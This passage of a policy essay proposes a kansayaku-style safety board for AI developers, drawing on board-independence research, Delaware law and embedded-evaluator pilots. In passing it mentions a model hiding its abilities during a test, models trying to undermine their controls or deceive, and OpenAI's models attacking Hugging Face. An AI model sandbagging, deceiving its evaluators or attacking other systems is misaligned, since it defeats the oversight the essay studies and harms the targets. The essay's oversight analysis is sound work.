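This result depends on one board both advising and monitoring. It is therefore a weaker argument than it first seems for putting insiders on an AI developer's safety committee, even though executives in a race to release a model presumably value control very highly. Adams and Ferreira also consider a company with separate boards for advice and monitoring, and find that the monitoring board should always be fully independent. Its members give no advice, so the chief executive has less reason to confide in them however friendly they are.

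Kansayaku are closer to this second case, since they audit the directors rather than advise on strategy. The model therefore supports choosing outsiders. It also predicts that executives who value control will not volunteer information to them, so independent overseers need a right to demand it. Kansayaku have that right by statute. The SSC's chair is guaranteed only the information that the company's directors receive.

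In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), Tim Baldenius, Xiaojing Meng and Lin Qiu compare friendly boards, which communicate well with the chief executive, with aggressive ones, which put more effort into gathering their own information. In their model, a mildly friendly board is best when the chief executive is well informed, and a mildly hostile one is best otherwise. They also predict less friendly boards where directors can get information easily. Giving a safety committee direct access to test results would make information easier to get, and so weaken the case for friendly members.

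In *When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?*, Isaka (2016) uses a model to ask why many Japanese companies preferred boards of insiders, who bring no outside knowledge. In the model, shareholders usually do better with outsiders. The main exception is when a chief executive is afraid to consult them. A poorly informed chief executive still has a reason to consult insiders, who can supply missing facts about the company. Isaka also looked informally at listed companies and saw fewer outside directors in technically demanding industries such as machinery, cars and chemicals. That fits the argument about expertise, although companies in those industries may just be more traditional.

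None of these models proves whether insiders monitor well or badly. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that insiders may understand a company better, but assume that their dependence on the chief executive outweighs this. They note that without this assumption, the ideal board would be full of insiders. The models also measure boards by what shareholders gain, so a board that is ideal by that measure may still allow a release whose dangers fall on everyone else.

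### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), the most relevant American study, counts directors as "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office, whether or not they once worked for the company. The reasoning is that the chief executive probably had some influence over their selection. The study covers companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% of all directors were co-opted.

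A board that monitors properly should be more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. Coles and colleagues measured how strongly dismissals depended on a company's stock returns over the previous year, relative to the market. The link was 1.33 on their scale at companies with an average share of co-opted directors. It was almost two-thirds weaker, at 0.48, when the share was one standard deviation higher, or roughly 79% of the board. If every director was co-opted, the link almost vanished.

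Formal independence did not significantly change the link. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors, while boards with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive monitored better. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, and a closer connection between pay and performance did not explain the difference. Their companies also invested more in buildings and equipment.

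These findings are mostly correlations. A chief executive may be secure because the board is friendly, or may have outlasted most directors because the company was doing well. The study compares each company with itself over time and controls for the chief executive's tenure, which removes some of these explanations. It also uses a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required companies without a majority of independent directors to appoint more. These new directors counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office. The results were broadly similar, which makes it more likely that co-option itself weakens monitoring. They are not conclusive, because the companies that had to change were already different from the others.

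The measurements are also rough. Companies often describe a dismissal as a resignation, so the study counts every departure before age 60 as forced. The main calculation excludes companies that never had such a departure, because their data can't help identify what triggers one. This leaves 2,152 company-years.

Even so, the study is a reason not to rely on legal definitions of independence. A safety committee could meet such a definition while consisting entirely of professors and former officials who all joined at the chief executive's suggestion. But the date a director joined is only a proxy for who chose them, which is what matters. At a developer whose founder is still chief executive, every outside director joined after the chief executive, so all of them would count as co-opted. That would be misleading for Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors.

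### Japanese studies of outside auditors

Research on kansayaku has mostly used company accounts, because every listed company has them. In *Earnings Management and Internal Control in Bank-Dominated Corporate Governance*, Sakawa and Watanabel (2018) examined whether accounts were more reliable when one of the outside kansayaku came from a bank. Their sample covered 11,437 company-years from 2006 to 2014, drawn from non-financial companies with kansayaku boards in the top section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

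The researchers measured "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it has received. For example, a sale the customer has not yet paid for adds to profit but not to cash. The researchers estimated a normal level of accruals for each company from its industry, change in revenue and fixed assets. They treated accruals far above or below that level as a sign that managers might be adjusting profits.

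The average difference was 2.96% of assets at companies with a bank-appointed kansayaku and 3.40% at the others. After Sakawa and Watanabel allowed for company size, debt, profitability and other factors, the gap was about 0.2 percentage points. It was similar when they compared companies with a bank-appointed kansayaku to comparable companies without one. In the main results, neither outside directors nor a larger kansayaku board had this benefit.

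A gap of 0.2 points is small next to an average of about 3.3%, and it is a correlation. Banks may place their people at companies that already keep better accounts. Companies with bank-appointed kansayaku also had more debt, and matching can only adjust for differences the researchers could measure. The paper is also unclear about its central variable, which it describes as a ratio in one place and a number of people in another.

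The finding is still interesting because a kansayaku from the company's bank is not strictly independent. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's guidelines, as Sakawa and Watanabel apply them, exclude directors from commercial banks from the definition of independence. But a lender loses money if the accounts are false, and it often knows a good deal about its customer. An overseer with the right kind of interest may be more useful than one with none. An AI developer might look for overseers who would suffer from an accident, although nobody's private losses would match the public harm from a catastrophe.

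The same study supports keeping stock away from people who make sensitive judgements. Companies that gave executives stock options had discretionary accruals about 0.25 to 0.3 points higher. This is only a correlation, and it concerns executives rather than overseers.

*Outside Directors and the Japanese Board Room* (Bebenroth and Li, 2007) compared the proportion of outside kansayaku at 821 manufacturers with Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value plus its debts, divided by its assets. Companies with a higher proportion of outsiders tended to have a higher Q in 2004, and a relationship that strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time if no real one existed. The relationship was not significant in 2005. A significant result in only one of two years is weak evidence, and a high Q does not show that anyone prevented misconduct.

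All these studies share a weakness, which is that companies choose their own overseers. Outsiders would look harmful if troubled companies appointed them to reassure investors, and useful if well-run companies appointed them because they had nothing to hide. Watanabel and Sakawa found that companies with more debt were more likely to have an outside kansayaku in the early 1990s, before the law required one. Any later difference between companies with and without an outside kansayaku might come from the debt. Adams and colleagues warn that an apparently bad board may be a sensible response to a company's particular problems, so copying a more successful company's board could make things worse.

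The Japanese studies also do not compare what inside and outside kansayaku do when they find the same problem. That comparison would answer the question directly, but researchers would need to know what overseers found and chose not to report.

### Finding a problem and reporting it

An overseer is useful only if they find a problem and then report it. Insiders may be better at finding problems and outsiders better at reporting them, so which is preferable depends on how large each advantage is.

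An insider and an outsider can be equally effective overseers even if one is better at finding problems and the other is more likely to report them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insider has a 0.6 chance of finding a particular safety problem at an AI developer and a 0.3 chance of reporting it once found, while an outsider has a 0.2 chance of finding it and a 0.9 chance of reporting it. Each has a 0.18 chance of bringing the problem to light.

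If both sit on a committee, the insider is still reluctant to confront the executives but has a 0.6 chance of passing a finding to the outsider, who reports it with the usual probability of 0.9.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that somebody reports the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Insider alone | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Outsider alone | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Insider passes findings to outsider | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.324 |
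| The same, plus the outsider's own search | (1 − 0.64 × 0.8) × 0.9 | 0.439 |

The third row ignores anything the outsider finds alone. On that basis, the mixed committee does better than either person alone if the insider's chance of passing on a finding is greater than one-third, because 0.6 × ⅓ × 0.9 = 0.18. The last row includes the outsider's own search and assumes that the two people's chances of finding the problem are independent. The outsider then remains unaware of the problem only if the insider misses it or doesn't pass it on (probability 0.64), and the outsider's own search also fails (probability 0.8).

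Adding an insider always helps if the outsider keeps searching too, even if the insider rarely shares anything. But part-time members may stop searching because they assume a knowledgeable colleague would have told them about anything important. The one-third threshold then applies again. At Olympus, the kansayaku and the audit firm relied on each other in much this way.

The example also shows that a company has alternatives to appointing insiders. If better access and a few good staff doubled the outsider's chance of finding the problem to 0.4, the outsider alone would reach 0.36, which is higher than the 0.324 in the third row.

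The weakest assumption is that the insider is equally willing to share every finding. People are probably more open about small problems than about those that could end a friend's career or delay a major release. Suppose that four-fifths of problems are ordinary and one-fifth are grave, and that the insider passes on ordinary findings with probability 0.7 but grave ones with probability 0.2. The average probability of passing on a finding is still 0.6, so the committee's overall record looks just as good. But the chance that a grave problem is reported through the insider is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.108. If the outsider has stopped searching, the committee is worse at catching grave problems than the outsider alone would have been.

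The outsider's 0.9 is not guaranteed either. The outside kansayaku at Olympus knew of the insiders' doubts about the 2008 acquisition but, like the insiders, did not act on them.

### What follows for AI developers

Insiders are more useful for finding problems than for deciding what to do about them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder who knows the company in detail but also has several of the ties that weaken an overseer. Such a person can give a board valuable information but is a poor choice as the last check on a release, because if the officer and the chief executive misjudge a risk in the same way, someone else needs the power to overrule them.

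Never having worked for the company is not enough to make an overseer independent. Ideally, someone other than the chief executive would choose the overseers, they would own no stock in the company, and they could not take a job there soon after leaving. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust meets the first two conditions better than most kansayaku boards. It did not meet the third, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the Trust to an executive job at Anthropic shows.

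Strict oversight can make information harder to get, because executives have a reason to be careful about what they tell a committee that can stop a release, and a stronger reason if the committee is hostile. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023 and quickly reversed the decision, which CLS Blue Sky Blog describes as an extreme example of a bad relationship between a board and a chief executive. But making overseers friendlier is a risky way to obtain information, because their friendliness might also stop them from using it. A firm right of access to documents and staff avoids this problem, at least for information that somebody has written down.

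### Rare catastrophes

The statistical studies measure things that happen often. Every company has accruals each year, and enough chief executives in the American sample left for researchers to find a pattern. A catastrophe caused by an AI system might happen once or never, so no comparable data could show which overseers prevent it.

Suppose there are ten developers, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year if insiders oversee it, but a 0.5% chance if outsiders do. Outsiders would halve the risk, but the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 37% with insiders and 61% with outsiders. Such a decade would therefore be only weak evidence about which group oversees better, and getting stronger evidence would mean waiting for a catastrophe.

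Findings about how boards oversee ordinary performance may also be misleading about safety. Coles and colleagues judge a board partly by whether it dismisses a chief executive after poor stock returns. A chief executive who takes huge safety risks may produce excellent returns until something goes wrong, and a board that is strict about profits could encourage those risks. Similarly, a kansayaku from a bank may be good at spotting doubtful sales figures but unable to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

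Researchers could instead count smaller events, such as a committee demanding another test or delaying a release. These are much more common than catastrophes but difficult to interpret, because a committee that orders many delays may be unusually independent or may be overseeing an unusually careless company.

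## How could an AI developer build a kansayaku-style safety board?

An AI developer could not simply copy the Japanese rules, which rely on shareholders to elect the overseers and on a statute to give them powers. At most leading developers, a few people control the votes, and American company law has no office like the kansayaku. Nobody has tried to adapt the model to an AI developer, so any design is partly guesswork.

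### Who would elect the board?

At Anthropic, a shareholder vote would largely be a vote by management, because the co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's company, but the two boards have nearly the same members. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so it could elect anyone.

A developer could instead count only the votes of outside shareholders, meaning those who are not founders, executives or employees. American companies already hold votes like this to approve deals in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. But outside investors may want overseers who approve releases quickly, and one of them may dominate the vote. Microsoft, for example, owns 27% of OpenAI's company and develops AI itself.

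If the members chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, neither investors nor executives could pack the board, but nobody could correct a bad choice. As a compromise, a small panel from outside the company could nominate one candidate for each vacancy. The panel might include a retired judge, a safety regulator from another industry and a scientist chosen by a national academy. Outside shareholders could reject a candidate by a two-thirds vote but could not propose their own. The developer would have to choose the first panel, so management would always have some influence over the arrangement.

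### What would it check?

A kansayaku checks whether directors comply with the law and the company's articles, neither of which the directors can change by themselves. An AI developer's management, however, can usually rewrite the company's safety framework. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a February 2026 report that Anthropic would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one at least as good. Management may have sensible reasons for such a change, but an overseer who audits compliance with the framework cannot object once the framework permits what management wants to do.

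Management should therefore need the safety board's consent to loosen the framework. Stricter rules could take effect at once. Without consent, each model would stay under the version in force when its training began. One drawback is that management might promise less if it knew its promises would be hard to withdraw.

Some rules also belong in the company's charter, the American equivalent of the articles of incorporation. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that checks on a model's behaviour go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards, whereas rules about who decides and who can overrule them seldom change. The charter could require the developer to test the final version of a model before release and name the executive who must approve it, while the framework would specify the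 tests.

A developer may run every test and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. The safety board should therefore be able to ask whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, a somewhat broader role than auditing for legality.

### What could it stop, and could one member act alone?

The safety board should be able to stop only a short list of actions: releasing a model, using it more widely inside the company, training it past a capability threshold, weakening its safeguards, and giving its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another organisation. Vaguer powers invite disputes about what the board can stop. Fried and Reiter note that because many AI projects probably raise some safety or security issue, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might claim a veto over a wide range of decisions.

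Members would not vote on the company's board of directors, so they would never have to audit their own decisions. Their powers could depend on how many of them agree:

| Members who agree | Power |
|---|---|
| One of five | Demand documents, question staff, hire experts, and delay a release once by ten days |
| Three of five | Hold a release until the company follows its framework or fills a gap in the evidence; consent to looser rules; go to court |
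| Four of five | Hold a release that follows every rule for up to 90 days, if they expect grave harm to the public |

A calculation with invented figures shows why one member should be able to impose a short delay but not a long one. Suppose that each member, judging independently, has a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous release and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one.

| Who can stop the release | Chance of stopping a dangerous release | Chance of stopping a safe release |
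|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 92% | 23% |
| Any three members | 32% | 0.1% |

If three members must agree to stop a release, two-thirds of dangerous releases go ahead. If one member can stop a release for good, the board blocks nearly a quarter of safe ones. A ten-day delay gives a member who has noticed something time to show the others, and holds up safe releases by 2.3 days on average. In practice, members influence each other, so one person's objection may make the others look harder or may annoy them.

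Delay is still a serious objection. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a ten-day delay would use almost a tenth of that interval. If each of the five members could impose one in turn, they could use nearly half of the interval, so the members would share a single ten-day delay for each release.

### Setting it up under Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law, directors manage a company unless its charter gives some of their powers to someone else. OpenAI's corporate charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and protects those who comply from liability. A charter could also give a safety board the right to inspect records and to approve the acts on its list.

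Directors and shareholders can amend a company's charter, so the safety board would need protection from them. A special class of shares could provide it. Lichtenberg reports that only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock is for sale. Another class gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power to elect directors. A trust could hold a similar "safety share", and the company would need the trust's consent before changing the safety board's powers.

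A special share carries only the rights that the charter gives it. Anthropic's charter, as it stood in May 2026, did not clearly give the company's Trust the veto power that Bilanz attributes to it. Fried and Reiter saw only a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions. They also found that some board decisions might need approval from either 61% of the directors or a particular director chosen by investors. The Trust's four directors out of seven make up only 57%. The agreement listing those decisions was not public, and the share sale in November may have changed these terms.

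A contract is easier to arrange than a charter amendment. In 2024 Delaware changed its law to let a company promise a shareholder that it will not take specified actions without the consent of a named person or body. The trust that holds the safety share could sign such a contract, with the safety board named as the body whose consent is required. But a contract can be kept secret, as the one behind the SSC's approval right has been, and the parties can change it without disclosing the change.

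A developer that belongs to a larger company has a harder problem, because the parent controls its money and staff. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, proposes that merger agreements for companies with a social purpose create a subsidiary with an independent board, and that the law recognise a new duty on the parent to support the subsidiary's mission. A developer could adopt the first proposal on its own, but a court or legislature would have to create the duty.

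### Who can sue the directors now?

When a Delaware company has a claim against its directors, its board usually decides whether to sue. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but they generally have to show that the board wrongly refused to sue or could not decide fairly.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's company. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Members of the public cannot sue over that balance, because the directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can sue, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Fried and Reiter explain that the directors win if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved their decision. Directors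 who lose will usually owe no damages unless they had a conflict.

Giving a safety board the kansayaku's right to sue would therefore achieve little by itself. A specific rule would be much easier to enforce. If the charter forbade a release before the final version had been tested, the trust could ask a court to protect the rights attached to its share. The court would not have to decide whether the directors had balanced profit and safety properly.

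Even a well-drafted charter cannot fully replace a statute. Its rules do not bind a cloud provider or a former employee who has never agreed to them. A court would normally require security before halting a release, whereas a kansayaku does not have to provide any. The people whose consent the charter requires could also abolish the safety board if they all agreed. The safety share would need a vote on mergers and on moves to another state, or the company could escape the rules by getting a new charter.

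### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter object that investors fund OpenAI and Anthropic without having the last word, an objection that would also apply to a safety board. They call the people who can override investors "self-appointed mission guardians". The only other company they know of where such guardians had a mission that conflicted sharply with investors' interests is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

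When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the company an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private, and the directors apparently once persuaded Unilever not to close a factory.

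In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because its directors did not want its ice cream sold in the West Bank. Its owner, Unilever, had opposed the decision and was harmed by it. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts, and Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling in the West Bank permanently, so the decision led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

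Fried and Reiter call the danger of this double failure "Ben & Jerry's risk". They see the same pattern in OpenAI's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which nearly destroyed the company and ended with most of the directors leaving. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. These cases suggest that mission guardians can do too much, as well as give in to commercial pressure, which is what their critics usually worry about.

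Two failures are a small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement required the mission to stay consistent with the company's historical causes, such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and Fried and Reiter think the boycott went beyond these. A precise list of powers might have prevented the dispute or settled it sooner. Smaller powers would also help, because a ten-day delay doesn't threaten a company's survival the way dismissing its chief executive can.

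Fried and Reiter prefer to give investors what they call a kill switch. The lawyers who advised on Anthropic's Trust wrote in 2023 that a large majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The size of that majority is secret, but it grows over time. If the founders' special votes count towards it, other investors probably could not reach it without the founders. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use the switch when humanity is really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism. That seems optimistic, since investors and trustees would probably disagree about whether the danger was real. Letting investors remove individual members for misconduct, but not abolish the office, could give them some protection without a kill switch.

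### Choosing the members

The kansayaku's experience suggests that legal powers are of little use to people who do not want to use them, so the selection rules matter at least as much as the charter. Each has a cost:

| Rule | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An outside panel nominates members | Executives cannot choose their friends | The panel may misjudge what expertise is needed |
| A two-year gap between working for the developer and joining the board, and again after leaving it | Members rarely review their own decisions or hope for a job | Fewer candidates, with less recent knowledge |
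| At least three of five members have never worked for the developer | Former colleagues cannot outvote the outsiders | Outsiders need longer to learn how the company works |
| At least one member is full-time | Somebody sees the daily work | That member may grow close to the staff |
| No shares or options in any AI developer | Members gain nothing personally from a release | Some experts would have to give up a fortune |
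| A single five-year term, with one seat falling vacant each year | Members do not need anybody's approval to stay | A weak member may remain for years |
| Removal only for misconduct or incapacity, by two-thirds of outside shareholders' votes | Executives cannot threaten members with dismissal | A merely stubborn member is almost impossible to remove |
| Own staff and a fixed budget | Management cannot starve an investigation | Some work is done twice, and more people know secrets |

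The ban on shares would probably exclude more candidates than any other rule. A researcher who joined a leading developer early might have to sell stock and give up options worth millions of dollars. High fixed pay would help, though it might also make members anxious to keep the job. Restricting members to one term would reduce that problem because nobody could reappoint them.

Staggered terms would slow an attempt to take control of the board. With one vacancy a year, even someone who controlled the nominating panel would need three years to replace a majority. Anthropic's founders have planned something similar for its directors. According to KSL, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms once most of the founders have gone. The trustees, however, serve one-year terms, so a trustee who annoys the others may soon be replaced.

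Money should not be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Just 0.01% of that is $80 million, enough to pay a sizeable staff for several years. The charter should set the budget by a formula, because an annual negotiation would let management punish the safety board.

More staff also increases the risk of leaks, and a developer's secrets may be dangerous as well as valuable. Gomez and colleagues describe several precautions for internal auditors that would suit a safety board. The board could reserve the most sensitive material for a few people, have them read it in a secure room, and limit how long they have access. It could have the right to see everything without being allowed to take copies.

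### A disputed release

Suppose a developer has a five-member safety board. Iyer, the full-time member, ran tests for the company until two years ago. Brandt investigated aircraft accidents, Duarte studies dangerous viruses, Moss is a retired judge, and Kemp audited banks.

The company plans to release a model on Monday. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and according to the test report, this one falls just below that level. Iyer reads the logs as well as the report and finds that the testers used a version from before the last three weeks of training. Management had recently changed the framework to allow tests on a "substantially similar" version. The safety board never consented to that change, so the company still has to test the final version.

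The chief executive refuses to wait, because a rival is about to release its own model. Iyer imposes the ten-day delay without needing anyone's agreement. Duarte hires an outside laboratory at the company's expense. The final version stays below the danger level on four tests and exceeds it on the fifth, which the company's scientists call badly designed.

The members meet on the ninth day. Duarte thinks that the scientists may be right about the test, but that the company should design a better one before releasing the model. Iyer and Brandt agree. Moss and Kemp consider the result too ambiguous to justify more delay. Three votes are enough to hold the release until the company fills the gap in the evidence. The company could argue in court that the safety board has exceeded its powers, but a new test would be quicker. The company designs one, finds that the model does exceed the danger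 level, adds the stronger safeguards and releases the model two weeks later.

The company has lost more than three weeks and perhaps some customers. Nobody will ever know whether the original release would have hurt anyone, so the chief executive may go on believing that the delay was pointless.

If the company had tested the final version properly and found it safe by its own standard, Duarte might still have thought the standard too weak. Duarte could have delayed the release by ten days, but would have needed three colleagues' support to delay it longer. If Iyer had read only the test report, the model would have been released on Monday with the safety board's apparent approval.

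A safety board that misses a problem may do more harm than having no board, because it may falsely reassure customers and regulators, who then watch the company less closely. Its annual report should therefore state what the members found, what they did not check, and any requests the company refused.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team would be cheaper and quicker to set up than a safety board. Schuett bases the case for an internal audit team on the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. Engineers and product managers control the risks their own work creates. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance help and challenge them. Internal auditors tell the board of directors whether both groups are doing their jobs, and take no part in that work themselves.

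Studies of other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This may be partly because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors, and none of the studies concerned dangerous AI models. Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices.

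Gomez and colleagues turn the proposal into practical choices about what to audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access. Auditors could test the models themselves, which gives the most direct evidence of danger but needs scarce experts and may delay releases. They could also examine the surrounding systems, such as the controls against model theft, or the company's rules for making decisions. These audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer. An annual audit would be too slow for some purposes, since a developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release three between audits.

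Gomez and colleagues favour appointing a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The company can then restrict its most sensitive information to a few employees without relying on those employees for every judgement. The EU's Code of Practice lets signatories choose this or another arrangement.

Internal auditors could not stop a release, and they would still be employees. They would be most useful alongside a safety board, which could read their reports and ask them to investigate. To make capture harder, the company could require the safety board's consent before appointing or dismissing the chief auditor or setting their pay. Japan gives kansayaku similar control over the accounting auditor.

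### Outside assessors inside the company

Outside assessors have stronger reasons to be candid than employees do, but they usually see only what the developer shows them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Allowing this time is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also lets a developer delay embarrassing news.

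On September 12, 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. In November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about.

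Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the findings.

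Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

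The critics are right that this is not what Altman promised. An employee with a worry is unlikely to share it if the company will hear about the conversation first. But the pilots are an improvement on METR's terms in June. OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but both can tell readers if the removals affect their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but makes the same complaint about access. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their training.

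The pilots may help the SSC more than they help the public. Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. This gives the SSC, which is part-time and appears to have no staff of its own, some expert help for at least six weeks. A permanent safety board could choose the assessors itself and decide what they may see. The developer would still pay, but it could no longer end an awkward investigation by letting the agreement expire.

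### Public regulation

A developer that voluntarily sets up a strict safety board may lose business to one that does not. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because competitors would rush to take up whatever those companies gave up. Their argument is too pessimistic about accidents that one developer could cause alone, but it is a strong reason to apply the same rules to every developer.

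Governments can also compel people to answer questions. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. A company cannot use a contract to refuse such a demand. But regulators often act after an incident, and state attorneys general may lack the staff or political support to supervise a powerful developer closely.

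After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of strengthening SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. The company could adopt independent audits before the law requires them, although it would bear costs that its competitors avoid.

A legislature could require every large developer to have a safety board. The statute could give members the kansayaku's rights to question any employee, charge the company for expert advice and ask a court to halt a dangerous act without providing security. It could also forbid executives from nominating them. The state would not have to judge each model itself, which would suit legislators who doubt their own expertise. But it would have to check that the boards were doing their job, because companies may still look for overseers who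 are unlikely to challenge them.
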